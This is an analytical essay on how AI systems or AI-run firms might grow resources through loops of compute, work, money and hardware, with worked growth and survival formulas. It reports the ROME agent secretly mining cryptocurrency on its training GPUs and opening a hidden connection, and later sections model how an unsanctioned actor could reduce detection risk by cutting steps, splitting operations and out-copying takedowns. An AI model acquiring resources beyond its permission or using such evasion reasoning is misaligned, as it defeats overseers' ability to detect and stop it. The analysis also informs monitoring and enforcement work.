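# Multi-step conversion chains and compounding losses in AI resource acquisition

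## Computing power, work, money and hardware as steps on a route

In the study of advanced AI, resource acquisition means gaining things that let an AI system, or a company that runs on one, do more. The most familiar are computing power and money. The holder of one resource usually needs another. Someone with processors but no money has to put the processors to work, sell what they produce and spend the income on more processors. Each step takes time, can increase or reduce value, and may attract attention. How quickly power accumulates depends on how these gains, losses, delays and risks combine.

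### Resources and conversions

A resource here is anything an actor can hold and use to reach a goal. Six matter most. Computing power is running time on processors, today mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models. AI work is what the models produce while they run, such as code, designs or research results. Money includes cryptocurrency, which its owner controls with a secret key and without a bank. Hardware is the chips, buildings and power equipment themselves, rather than time spent using them. Data is what models learn from. Authority is permission that other people and institutions recognise, such as a bank account, a signature on a contract or a login to a company's servers.

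A conversion is a step that turns one resource into another. Computing power becomes work when a model runs, and money becomes computing power when somebody rents a GPU. *Athanor* (2026) describes a research campaign, run by AI agents, that involved both conversions. With GPU time valued at $3.49 an hour, the median on-demand rental price for chips of that class, the campaign cost about $11,800. Running the agents accounted for 9% of that, and the experiments they launched accounted for the rest.

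Work becomes money when somebody pays for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Money can also buy human labour. Luna, an AI agent running a San Francisco shop, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026).

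Work also becomes data when developers record what agents do and use the recordings for training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the developers of ROME, an AI agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, had other agents do programming tasks and recorded them, producing 76,000 tasks and recordings for training. Money becomes hardware when a company buys chips instead of renting them, and the hardware becomes computing power only after the company has found a building and electricity and switched the machines on.

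Authority is different because using it seldom uses it up. A bank account remains after each payment, but many payments are impossible without one. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) treats technology similarly in its mathematical model of an agent gathering resources. Some actions in the model exchange input resources for output resources, and only an agent that already has the right technology can take them. A lack of authority can prevent an AI system from making a conversion even when it has the money and skill to do so. Qu and colleagues note that AI agents have no legal identity as persons and so have trouble with ordinary banking, which is why their proposed designs rely on cryptocurrency.

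### Routes and loops

A route is a sequence of conversions from the resource an actor holds to the resource it wants. A loop is a route that ends with the resource it started with, so the actor can repeat it.

If an actor wants hardware and spends $1,000 on it, the route ends there. A better price would get it more hardware, but the purchase wouldn't supply another $1,000 to spend. The actor could instead use the $1,000 to rent computing power, sell the resulting work for $1,100 and put all of it into the next round. At the same rate of return, the second round would bring in $1,210, and after ten rounds the actor would have about $2,590. The gains compound because each one enlarges the base for the next. If every round returned only 90 cents on the dollar, ten rounds would leave about $350.

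Repeating a route produces compound growth only when the proceeds come back as a larger input. An actor that takes out its $100 profit after every round has a steady income and no growth. The same holds for an actor that repeats a one-way route with a fresh supply from outside. A machine running on borrowed electricity, for example, earns $10 a day for as long as the supply lasts, unless its owner spends the earnings on a second machine. When growth does compound, its rate is the natural logarithm of the gain per round, divided by the time a round takes.

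Three loops recur in arguments about AI:

- The rental loop goes from computing power to work to money to rented computing power.
- The building loop goes from computing power to work to money to owned hardware, and from there to running computing power.
- The software loop goes from computing power to AI research to more capable or cheaper AI, with no sale or purchase in between. It closes because cheaper AI gets more work out of the same chips.

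Benson-Tilsen and Soares formally define something similar to the loop, a "cheap lunch", which is a plan that needs some resources to start but doesn't permanently use them up. Their example is a solar panel, which takes energy to make and later generates enough to replace it. The definition assumes that the plan preserves what the agent puts in, which real businesses can't guarantee. Much of the disagreement about AI resource acquisition is about whether the loops open to AI systems return as much as they consume.

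### Five properties of a conversion

Yield is the value that comes out of a conversion for each unit of value put in. At market prices, $100 buys $100 worth of GPU time, so renting has a yield of about 1, less fees. If the work done in that time sells for $150, the yield from computing power to money is 1.5. The loop gain is the product of the yields around a loop, which is about 1.5 in this example. Holdings grow only if the gain exceeds 1. Since renting at market prices adds no value, a rental loop grows only if the work sells for more than the computing power cost.

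Loss is the part of the input that contributes nothing to the output. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research tasks on a simulated GPU and measured how they used the time. The agents spent 52% of it on work the answer needed and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the GPU idle for the remaining 26%. Losses lower a step's yield, but a wasteful step can still be profitable. If the seller in the example above had wasted GPU time at this rate, $52 of the $100 would have paid for all the useful work, and the yield without the waste would have been nearly 2.9. Some of this loss can be prevented. A purpose-built mix of prompts and ordinary code removed over 80% of the extra time across five models, though telling the agents to finish faster or to keep every GPU busy did not fix the problem.

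Delay is the time between putting a resource in and getting the next one out, and it is easy to confuse with loss. In the *Athanor* campaign, the agents were active for about 9% of their hours and spent 87% waiting for experiments to finish, yet less than 1% of the GPU time was lost to chips sitting idle because their agents had not responded. The waiting made the campaign longer but wasted very little GPU time, which was the expensive resource. A long delay may be only a nuisance on a one-way route, but in a loop it also slows every later round.

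Capacity is the most that a conversion can handle in a given time before its yield falls. A website can sell only so many blog posts before nobody reads the extra ones, and a supplier can rent out only the chips it has. Capacity can also shrink, as when the computing platform behind the *Athanor* campaign took back three of its four groups of GPUs while the research was still running.

Detection risk is the chance that somebody catches the actor and stops it. Risk per step is the chance of being caught at each conversion, for instance when a bank checks a payment, so an actor facing mainly this risk gains from taking fewer steps. Risk per month is the rate of being caught while holding resources, for instance when a cloud company reviews its accounts. If this is the main risk, the actor gains from finishing sooner.

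### Where the question comes from

Omohundro argued early on, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His illustration, which also appears in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot built only to play chess. It needs computing power to run and could use money for chess books and tutors, so acquiring each becomes a subgoal. Speed also matters in this argument, because resources acquired early are useful for longer and give their holder a lead over rivals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on the legal identity of AI agents, contrasts computing power with food, since a person can eat only so much but an agent with more computing power can run more copies of itself.

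Philosophers have since argued for narrower conclusions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. He also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. This limits what the claim can predict, though less so for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether agents would pursue power just because it is useful. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

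Thorstad's objection is a good one against the prediction of catastrophe, but it is weaker against the modest claim that some AI systems will gather resources, partly because people now instruct them to. The simulations in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) also give this claim some experimental support, since agents produced, exchanged and acquired resources without any economic instructions. However, the researchers built a world in which agents needed energy to keep operating and could get more through productive activity, so the result concerns how agents respond to scarcity and doesn't show what they would want without it.

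The question took practical form in 2023, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined a system as capable of it to the extent that the system can do all of the following on its own:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online
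- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into additional computing power
- copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software onto new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The first two abilities already form a two-step loop, in which computing power earns money and money buys computing power. The third lets the system use what it has bought, and the fourth keeps the loop going when conditions change. The definition does not require the system to escape its developer's control, because theft or a leak might put the weights within its reach anyway. Kinniment and colleagues worried that copies would then spend their income on further copies. The agents they tested, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, could complete only the easiest of twelve related tasks, but this is weak evidence about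 models three years newer.

Qu and colleagues later made the loop explicit. Their "economic loop" sustains itself when expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and retrying failed attempts. This means that the expected loop gain, revenue divided by cost, must be at least 1. Their "replication loop" begins once the agent has saved enough to pay for another copy, and the line of copies persists if new ones start up faster than copies can be shut down. Simple software can already do part of this. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program that pays for commercial server space in Bitcoin and starts a copy of itself there. The program needs no intelligence to turn money into computing power, which suggests that earning the money is the harder half of the loop.

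### Who does the converting

Most of the safety literature considers an AI acting without permission. In one small real case, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the ROME team's training servers, and the developers traced it to their own agent. The agent had used GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, performing calculations that a payment network rewards with coins. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It had not been prompted to do either, and *Let It Flow* attributes both to side effects of trial-and-error training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described cryptocurrency as a pathway into the economy for such agents. Such an agent pays nothing for its computing power, so even an inefficient conversion is profitable to it. However, it lacks authority to use that computing power and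 can be detected, as this one was. The team did not report any spending of the proceeds, so this route ran only one way, from computing power to money.

An AI whose owner has openly told it to earn money can have a bank account and run a lawful business without hiding, but it must pay for what it uses and find willing customers. In an early example, *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reported that Andon Labs had moved on to whole stores and cafés within a year. But agents told to make money have also lost it in the tests behind Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* and Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026).

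A company whose AI does most of the work has the widest choice of routes, since it can sign long contracts, borrow and raise money from investors. Anthropic is a partial example, with more than 80% of its production code going through Claude, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, identifies the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. It puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Such a company has little reason to worry about being discovered. Its risk is commercial, because its commitments are fixed while its customers can leave, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

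Outside investment also makes a company's loop gain hard to infer from its size. According to Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, while its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. Most of the money it could spend on computing power had therefore come from investors who expected the loop to become profitable, and only a little from the loop itself.

### Four views of what sets the pace

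Nobody has yet published an empirical model of the whole network of conversions. The views below are partly reconstructed from work on related questions, and they differ on which feature of the network matters most.

- The best route sets the pace, because a capable actor will find the loop that grows fastest and move its resources there.
- The scarcest step sets the pace, because a loop can carry no more than its narrowest conversion allows, however good the others are.
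- Long routes fail before they pay, because losses multiply from step to step and every added step is another chance to break down or be caught.
- Shortcuts make the chain a poor guide, because an actor that can steal, persuade or improve its own software may get what it wants without completing the steps.

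## How gains, losses, delays and risk combine on one route

All four views are claims about the yield and delay of each conversion, the number of conversions, and the risk of being caught. For a single loop, short formulas connect these quantities to the speed of growth. Biologists use the same formulas for populations and epidemics, which also multiply by some factor in each round, after a delay. Nobody has fitted these formulas to the holdings of a real AI system, so the AI examples here use invented numbers.

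### Yields multiply

An actor that puts $1,000 through two conversions with yields of 0.9 and 1.5 has $900 after the first and $1,350 after the second. If the conversions came in the opposite order, it would have $1,500 and then the same $1,350. The order makes no difference to the product, which for a loop is the loop gain:

G = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ

Here y₁ is the yield of the first conversion and n is the number of conversions.

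To calculate a step's yield, we need a value for what it produces, and some of the things an actor holds partway round a loop have no market price. The loop gain is the same whatever values we assign them. Suppose an AI system uses 100 GPU-hours to write 50 reports, sells them for $8 each and spends the $400 on GPU time at $3.41 an hour. It gets 117.3 hours, so the loop gain is 1.173. Valuing an unsold report at $10 instead of $5 would double the calculated yield of the writing and halve that of the selling, so the product would stay the same.

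Because yields multiply, small losses at each step become a large total loss on a long route. Ten steps that each lose 10% keep 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the value put in. If these ten steps belong to a loop, an eleventh must return more than 2.87 times its input for holdings to grow. If each step lost 5% instead, the ten steps would keep 60%, and the eleventh would need to return more than 1.67 times its input.

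Losses also compound when chemists build complicated molecules. *Synergy Effects in the Chemical Synthesis and Extensions of Multicomponent Reactions (MCRs)* gives figures for two natural compounds. An eight-step route to eurystatin has an average yield of 86% per step, and 29% of the material remains at the end. A 45-step route to ecteinascidin-743 leaves only 0.076%. Losing about 15% of the remaining material at each of the 45 steps would be enough to produce that result, without any single disastrous step.

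The comparison with chemistry is limited because a reaction can't produce more than 100% of its possible output, so a chemist can only reduce the losses or the number of steps. A sale can bring in several times what the work cost, so one very profitable step can make up for losses in many others.

Compounding losses depend on how many steps each unit of value passes through. If an actor spends half its money on five steps that prepare servers and the other half on five steps that prepare software, and each step loses 10%, each half keeps 59% of its value. Doing the two jobs side by side therefore loses less than putting all the money through ten steps in a row.

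Failed attempts, which Qu and colleagues count among an agent's costs, also lower the yield. Suppose each attempt at a job uses $10 of computing power and a successful one earns $50. If one attempt in four succeeds, the agent spends $40 for each $50 it earns, a yield of 1.25. If one in two succeeds, the yield is 2.5. The agent can continue after this kind of failure as long as it has money for the next attempt.

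### Delays add

The loop time, T, is the sum of the delays around the loop. After one round the actor holds G times what it started with, and after k rounds Gᵏ times. Since t months contain t/T rounds, its holdings after t months are the starting amount multiplied by G^(t/T). The same growth can be written as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate:

r = ln G / T

The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, so ln G is the sum of the logarithms of the yields. Yields above 1 increase this sum and yields below 1 reduce it. Growing holdings double every ln 2 / r months, or about 0.693 / r.

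In epidemiology, G corresponds to the reproductive number, the average number of people each patient infects, and T to the time between one infection and the next. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, give the same equation as R = e^(rT) for a disease in which every interval is equally long. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* points out that the reproductive number alone is not enough to work out how quickly cases will rise. Similarly, a loop's growth rate cannot be worked out from its gain alone.

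The growth rate is the sum of the logarithms of the steps' yields divided by the sum of their delays. *Improved Algorithms for Computing the Cycle of Minimum Cost-to-Time Ratio* (Bringmann, Hansen and Krinninger, 2017) describes how to find the loop with the best ratio of this form in a large network, which matters when an actor can choose among many loops.

### A rental loop and a building loop

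Consider an actor that can run either of two loops. In the rental loop, it wastes 5% of its computing power while working, sells the work for 1.30 times the value of the computing power that went into it, and loses 5% in fees when it rents more. The three yields are 0.95, 1.30 and 0.95, and a round takes one month:

- G = 0.95 × 1.30 × 0.95 = 1.173
- r = ln 1.173 / 1 = 0.160 a month
- doubling time = 0.693 / 0.160 = 4.3 months

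In the building loop, the actor does the work, sells it, buys hardware and gets the hardware running. Owned chips can supply much more computing power over their life than the same money would rent, so suppose that these four steps together triple the value put in. A round takes 18 months:

- G = 3.0
- r = ln 3.0 / 18 = 0.061 a month
- doubling time = 0.693 / 0.061 = 11.4 months

The calculation assumes that the actor reinvests everything and that each step's yield stays the same in every round and for any amount. A capacity limit would eventually slow either loop.

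The rental loop makes only $173 of profit per round on each $1,000, compared with $2,000 for the building loop, but it grows more than twice as fast because its rounds are much shorter. One building round takes 18 months and turns $1,000 into $3,000. In that time, the rental loop completes 18 rounds and turns $1,000 into about $17,700. To match this growth, the building loop would have to return 17.7 times its input each round, or keep its current gain and finish each round in 6.9 months.

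How fast a data centre owner's holdings can compound therefore depends on how long the money is tied up as well as on the return. Other plausible numbers would reverse the order, so the example doesn't show that renting beats building in practice. If competition cut the price of the work to 1.15 times its computing cost, the rental loop's gain would fall to 1.038 and its growth rate to 0.037, well below that of the building loop.

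### What improving one step does

A 10% improvement in any yield multiplies G by 1.10 and so adds ln 1.10, or 0.095, to its logarithm. In the rental loop, raising the sale yield from 1.30 to 1.43 takes the growth rate from 0.160 to 0.255 a month, and so does raising either of the other yields from 0.95 to 1.045. This equivalence holds only for proportional improvements. An extra ten cents of output per dollar raises growth more at a step that returns 95 cents than at one that returns $1.30, because it is a larger share of the smaller amount.

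Some steps have little room to improve. If the 0.95 at the renting step consists only of fees, abolishing them raises the yield to 1 and adds 0.051 to the growth rate, which is the most that step can add. The sale has no such limit, so an actor looking for a large improvement would look first at the price it can get for its work or the amount of work it gets out of each chip, even though the formula gives every step the same weight.

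The equal weighting also depends on all of the value passing through every step. Bienvenu and Legendre (2013), in *A General Formula for the Generation Time*, prove that when a population moves through a network of stages, the effect of a small proportional change at one step equals how often a typical unit passes through that step. In a single loop, this frequency is the same for every step. If only a fifth of an actor's money went through a cryptocurrency exchange, and the rest took an equally good path, a small saving at the exchange would count about a fifth as much as the same saving at a step that all the money passes through.

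The value of saved time, by contrast, depends on its share of the loop time. Cutting the building loop from 18 months to 17 raises its growth rate by 5.9%, from 0.061 to 0.065. Cutting a week from the one-month rental loop, about a quarter of its length, raises its rate by a third, to 0.213. Within a loop, saving a month on any step has the same effect, whether the step is getting a grid connection or finding customers.

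In the building loop, a 10% better yield is worth as much as saving 1.4 months, about 8% of the loop time. In the rental loop, it is worth as much as saving 11 days out of a month. Yield matters more in the rental loop because each round makes only 17 cents of profit per dollar, so 10% more proceeds greatly increases what is left to reinvest after covering costs.

The same sensitivity makes the rental loop vulnerable to new fees. A 10% fee anywhere in the loop would cut its growth rate by two thirds, from 0.160 to 0.054 a month, and a 15% fee would make its growth negative. A 10% fee in the building loop would lower its monthly rate only from 0.061 to 0.055.

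### When the proceeds come back gradually

So far we have assumed that all the proceeds of a round arrive together at its end. Owned hardware brings in revenue for as long as it runs, so some of the money arrives early and some late. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that spreading returns over time makes growth faster if the total gain and the average delay stay the same. The early returns produce further returns, which more than make up for the wait for the late ones.

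Their general method, which demographers call the Lotka–Euler equation, is to find the growth rate at which all the returns on one unit of input, each discounted by e^(−rt) for the month t in which it arrives, add up to 1. Suppose that half of the building loop's threefold return comes back after 9 months and half after 27, so that the average is still 18:

1 = 1.5e^(−9r) + 1.5e^(−27r)

The solution is r = 0.072, so holdings double in 9.6 months instead of 11.4. If returns began at once and then declined exponentially, with the same average delay, the equation would reduce to r = (G − 1) / T. The growth rate would be 0.111 and holdings would double in 6.2 months.

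For a loop that grows, ln G / T is therefore the slowest rate consistent with its gain and average delay. The size of the error depends on how much the delays vary. By Wallinga and Lipsitch's rule of thumb for roughly bell-shaped delays, a gain inferred from an observed growth rate is off by less than 5% if the standard deviation of the delay is less than 46% of the doubling time. For the building loop, that limit is about five months. In their influenza example, where delays vary little, the simple formula gives a reproductive number of 1.77, and using the observed spread of delays gives 1.73.

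In this example, the rental loop stays ahead of even the building loop with exponential returns, at 0.160 against 0.111, but the gap is much smaller than the simple formula gives. Estimating the growth of a company that owns its chips requires knowing when its revenue arrives as well as how much it receives.

### Adding the risk of being caught

Now suppose the actor operates without permission and loses everything if it is caught. Risk per month and risk per step then affect its growth quite differently.

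If an actor faces a constant risk h per month, the chance that it is still free after t months is e^(−ht). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses the same expression for an animal whose food store may be raided and for a lender whose debtor may default. In both cases, the expected value of the reward falls exponentially with the wait. An actor that keeps reinvesting also grows its holdings at rate r, so after t months its expected holdings are multiplied by e^(rt) × e^(−ht), a net growth rate of r − h.

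A risk rate of 0.05 a month, which is a 4.9% chance of being caught in any month, lowers both growth rates by 0.05. The rental loop's rate falls from 0.160 to 0.110 and the building loop's from 0.061 to 0.011. Risk per month never changes which loop grows faster, since it subtracts the same amount from each rate, but it cuts the slower loop's rate by a larger proportion. The building loop's doubling time rises from 11.4 months to more than five years.

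Under a risk per step, q, the actor gets through a round of n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The expected gain per round is G × (1 − q)ⁿ, and the growth rate of expected holdings becomes:

(ln G + n ln(1 − q)) / T

Each step is an opportunity to be caught, so the rental loop does worse here. It goes through three steps every month, or 54 in 18 months, while the building loop goes through only four in that time.

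| Risk of being caught | Rental loop: growth rate per month | Doubling time | Building loop: growth rate per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 4.3 months | 0.061 | 11.4 months |
| 0.05 per month | 0.110 | 6.3 months | 0.011 | 63 months |
| 2% per step | 0.099 | 7.0 months | 0.057 | 12.3 months |
| 3.5% per step | 0.053 | 13 months | 0.053 | 13 months |
| 5% per step | 0.006 | 118 months | 0.050 | 14.0 months |

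When the risk is 2% a step, the rental loop still grows faster than the building loop. At about 3.5% they grow equally fast, and above that the building loop grows faster. The rental loop stops growing when the risk reaches 5.2% a step, while the building loop can keep growing at risks up to 24%. If detection happens mainly at transactions, the loop that grows fastest when risk is ignored may be a poor choice for an actor that has to hide.

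At a risk rate of 0.07 a month, the building loop's expected holdings shrink, but they would grow if the actor could finish a round in 12 months instead of 18, because each round would face fewer months of risk. Finishing sooner doesn't help when the risk applies to each step, however long the step takes. At a risk of 6% a step, the rental loop's expected holdings shrink by about 2.6% each round, so running the rounds twice as fast would make them shrink twice as fast.

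At 5% a step, cutting the rental loop from three conversions to two without changing its gain would raise its growth rate from 0.006 to 0.057 and put it back ahead of the building loop. An actor might do this by doing work for its computing supplier in exchange for computing. By the same calculation, people trying to catch such an actor would do better to place checks at steps it can't combine or avoid.

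These figures assume that the actor loses everything. If a bank's check cost the actor only half of its holdings, a 2% risk per step would lower expected growth as much as a 1% risk of losing everything, and the actor could continue with the other half.

### Expected holdings and the chance of surviving

In the formula for expected growth, a 2% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a 2% fee, because each multiplies the expected yield of a step by 0.98. They are very different for the actor, because the fee takes only 2% while the risk could leave it with nothing.

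An actor that starts the rental loop with $1,000 goes through 72 steps in two years. If each step takes a 2% fee, the actor ends up with about $10,800. If each step instead carries a 2% chance of being caught and losing everything, the actor has a 23% chance (0.98⁷²) of ending up with about $46,300 and a 77% chance of ending up with nothing. The expected holdings are still $10,800, but no actor ends up with that amount. The probability of survival falls below one half at the 35th step, before the end of the first year.

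Over three years, the rental loop has expected holdings of about $35,500 and an 11% chance of survival, while the building loop has expected holdings of about $7,700 and an 85% chance of survival. Which is better depends on what the actor wants and how long it is willing to wait. If it needs ten times its starting amount, the rental loop can reach that in 15 months, with a 40% chance of getting there uncaught. The building loop needs three full rounds, or 54 months, but has a 78% chance of getting there uncaught.

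Observers also need both numbers. If a thousand separate actors ran the rental loop at this risk, about 767 would be caught within two years, which might look like effective enforcement. But the remaining 233 would each hold 46 times what they started with, and the combined holdings of the thousand would have grown nearly elevenfold.

Averages can mislead in a similar way when yields vary. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals whose growth switched at random between good and bad conditions. Good conditions multiplied the population by 1.29 in a generation. The researchers made bad conditions harsher whenever they made good ones more frequent, which kept the average factor at 1.005. A factor above 1 means that average population size grows, but almost every population died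 out when good conditions occurred more than half the time. The few populations that survived accounted for the growth in the average.

If the rental loop's sale yield were 2.2 in half the months and 0.4 in the other half, instead of a constant 1.30, the average would still be 1.30 and expected holdings would still grow by 17% a month. But the yields from one good month and one bad month multiply to only 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, so after the other losses a typical actor's holdings would shrink by about 15% a month. When yields vary, the average of their logarithms describes the usual outcome much better than the logarithm of their average.

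Even that corrected figure does not determine survival. Okabe and colleagues also held the typical growth factor fixed at 0.95 and found that the share of populations alive after 100 generations still changed with the amount of variation. The speed of growth and the chance of surviving to a particular date therefore have to be worked out separately.

Splitting the money among separate operations raises the chance that at least one survives, without changing the expected total. If the actor divides its $1,000 among ten rental operations, each with its own 2% risk per step, the expected total after two years is still $10,800, but the chance that at least one operation is still running rises from 23% to 93%. Okabe and colleagues likewise note that a population is much more likely to survive if its members disperse to places with different histories. The 93% figure assumes that the risks are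 independent, which they would not be if catching one operation led investigators to the others.

Qu and colleagues' condition for a line of AI agents to persist is that copying outpaces takedowns. If this holds, the expected number of copies grows, but bad luck can still end a particular line while it is small. In the simplest random model, with takedowns at half the rate of copying, a line that begins with one copy has an even chance of eventually dying out, while a line that begins with ten has a chance of about one in a thousand. Enforcement would therefore do the most good early, while there are few copies to find.

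### When the risk differs between actors

These survival figures assume that every renter faces the same risk. Suppose instead that half of a group face a risk of 1% a step and the other half, who are more careless, face 3%. The average is 2%, but after 72 steps 30% of the group are still free, compared with 23% if everyone had faced the average risk. Most of the careless renters have been caught by then, so about four in five of the survivors come from the low-risk half. The average risk per step among the survivors has therefore fallen to 1.4%, even though no one has become better at hiding.

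Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent might have a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. One reason to expect this is that longer tasks contain more steps, and failing at any of them can end the attempt. The agent's chance of success would then fall exponentially with the length of the task, and its half-life would be the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 90% of the time only at tasks of about nine minutes.

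Ord gave up the idea that an AI agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task in 2026, after later analyses suggested that the risk falls as the task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves behind those analyses can't establish that the risk falls. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curves, and so can tasks in which the risk rises.

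Zhao's remedy is to have an agent attempt each task more than once. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two attempts at the same task will usually end the same way, so how often attempts agree helps to separate differences between tasks from changes in risk during a task. In an earlier release of METR's data, the method gives some evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that task difficulty varies in the same way at every length.

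An estimate of detection risk would face the same difficulty, although being caught is different from failing at a task. Suppose investigators saw that operations that had lasted a year were rarely caught in the next month. This would not show that a typical operation becomes safer with age, because the careless ones might already have been caught. In that case, a new operation would still face the higher average risk at its first steps.

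## The view that the best route sets the pace

An actor that can run several loops can grow at the rate of the fastest one rather than their average. In the earlier example, the rental loop grows at 0.160 a month and the building loop at 0.061, so an actor that can run either, and wants only to grow, would put everything into renting. It would then grow just as fast even if hardware arrived late, lost half its value on the way or became impossible to buy. If real conversions work like this, a long list of things that AI systems convert badly is little help in estimating how quickly they could accumulate resources, and it would be more useful to know how good their best loop is.

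The case for this view rests on a mathematical result about networks, an economic model from the 1930s and several arguments about AI that rely on similar reasoning.

### Why switching between loops doesn't help

The possible conversions can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each resource and an arrow for each conversion. Each arrow is labeled with the conversion's delay in months and the natural logarithm of its yield. A loop's growth rate is the sum of its log yields divided by the sum of its delays.

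A dollar that moves through the graph for several years keeps returning to resources it has already passed through, and each return completes a loop. Removing these loops one at a time leaves a short path that visits no resource twice. None of the loops multiplied the dollar faster than the best loop would have in the same time. In a network of four resources, the leftover path has at most three conversions, so its effect doesn't grow over time. Over a long period, therefore, the dollar can't grow faster than the best loop's rate, however the actor switches between loops. Splitting the money doesn't help, because the same limit applies to each part.

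The actor can reach this limit if it has some way to convert its holdings into a resource in the best loop. A bad conversion on the way into the loop reduces its holdings only once, not every round as one inside the loop would.

### How to find the best loop

Suppose an actor can make seven conversions among four resources. The table below gives invented yields and delays for each. It includes the two earlier loops and adds the options of reselling hardware and working for a computing supplier in exchange for GPU time. The search described below uses the last two columns.

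| Conversion | Yield | Log yield | Delay in months | Log yield minus 0.10 × delay | Log yield minus 0.20 × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to work | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.5 | −0.101 | −0.151 |
| Work to money | 1.30 | 0.262 | 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| Money to computing power | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.1 | −0.061 | −0.071 |
| Money to hardware | 0.90 | −0.105 | 6 | −0.705 | −1.305 |
| Hardware to computing power | 2.70 | 0.993 | 11.1 | −0.117 | −1.227 |
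| Hardware to money | 0.85 | −0.163 | 1 | −0.263 | −0.363 |
| Work to computing power | 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.055 |

This network has only four loops, so we could calculate each rate separately. Ten resources, each convertible into every other, would form more than 1.1 million loops. Finding the one with the highest ratio without listing them all is called the maximum cycle ratio problem. George Dantzig and two colleagues first posed it in the 1960s. According to *Finding a Cycle with Maximum Profit-to-Time Ratio* (Chu, 1994), they showed that it could describe the problem of finding the tour that earns a cargo ship's owner the most profit per day.

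The standard method works by trial and error:

1. Guess a growth rate.
2. Multiply the guess by each arrow's delay and subtract the result from the arrow's log yield.
3. Check whether any loop still adds up to more than zero.
4. If one does, raise the guess. If none does, lower it.

The method works because a loop's adjusted total is its log gain minus the product of the guess and its loop time, which is positive only if the loop grows faster than the guess. At a guess of 0.10, the rental loop's three arrows add up to 0.060, so the guess is too low. At 0.20, they add up to −0.040 and every other loop's total is also negative, so the guess is too high. The rental loop's total is positive again at 0.15, but no loop's total is positive at 0.175. Halving the range a few more times gives 0.160.

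Bringmann and colleagues describe a way to do the third step without listing the loops, which would be slow. Applied to conversions, the method is to look for a price for each resource such that no conversion makes a profit after paying interest at the guessed rate. If such prices exist, no loop can make a profit, since none of its steps does. Otherwise, some loop grows faster than the guess. For the ten-resource network, a standard procedure needs about 900 comparisons per guess.

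A good first guess shortens the search. *Finding Minimum Cost to Time Ratio Cycles with Small Integral Transit Times* (Hartmann and Orlin, 1993) describes a method that tests the rate of a loop already found and stops if no other loop beats it. Starting from the building loop's rate of 0.061, we would find that the rental loop does better, move to its rate of 0.160, and find nothing better. Programmers can also use a ready-made routine in Boost, a collection of C++ code, where the winning loop is called "critical".

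Discounting also shows why the building loop does worse than the renting loop. The hardware path turns a dollar into $2.43 worth of computing power, but 17.1 months later. At a discount rate of 0.160 a month, that is worth 16 cents today, compared with 93 cents for renting.

Halving or doubling the yield on hardware purchases leaves this actor's best rate at 0.160, because those purchases are outside its best loop. Alternatives also limit the damage from losing a step. If the actor lost the ability to rent, it could still work for its supplier in exchange for computing power, though its best rate would fall to 0.063. But all three growing loops begin by turning computing power into work. If that yield fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the two short loops would start to shrink and only the building loop would still grow, at 0.051.

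### Von Neumann's expanding economy

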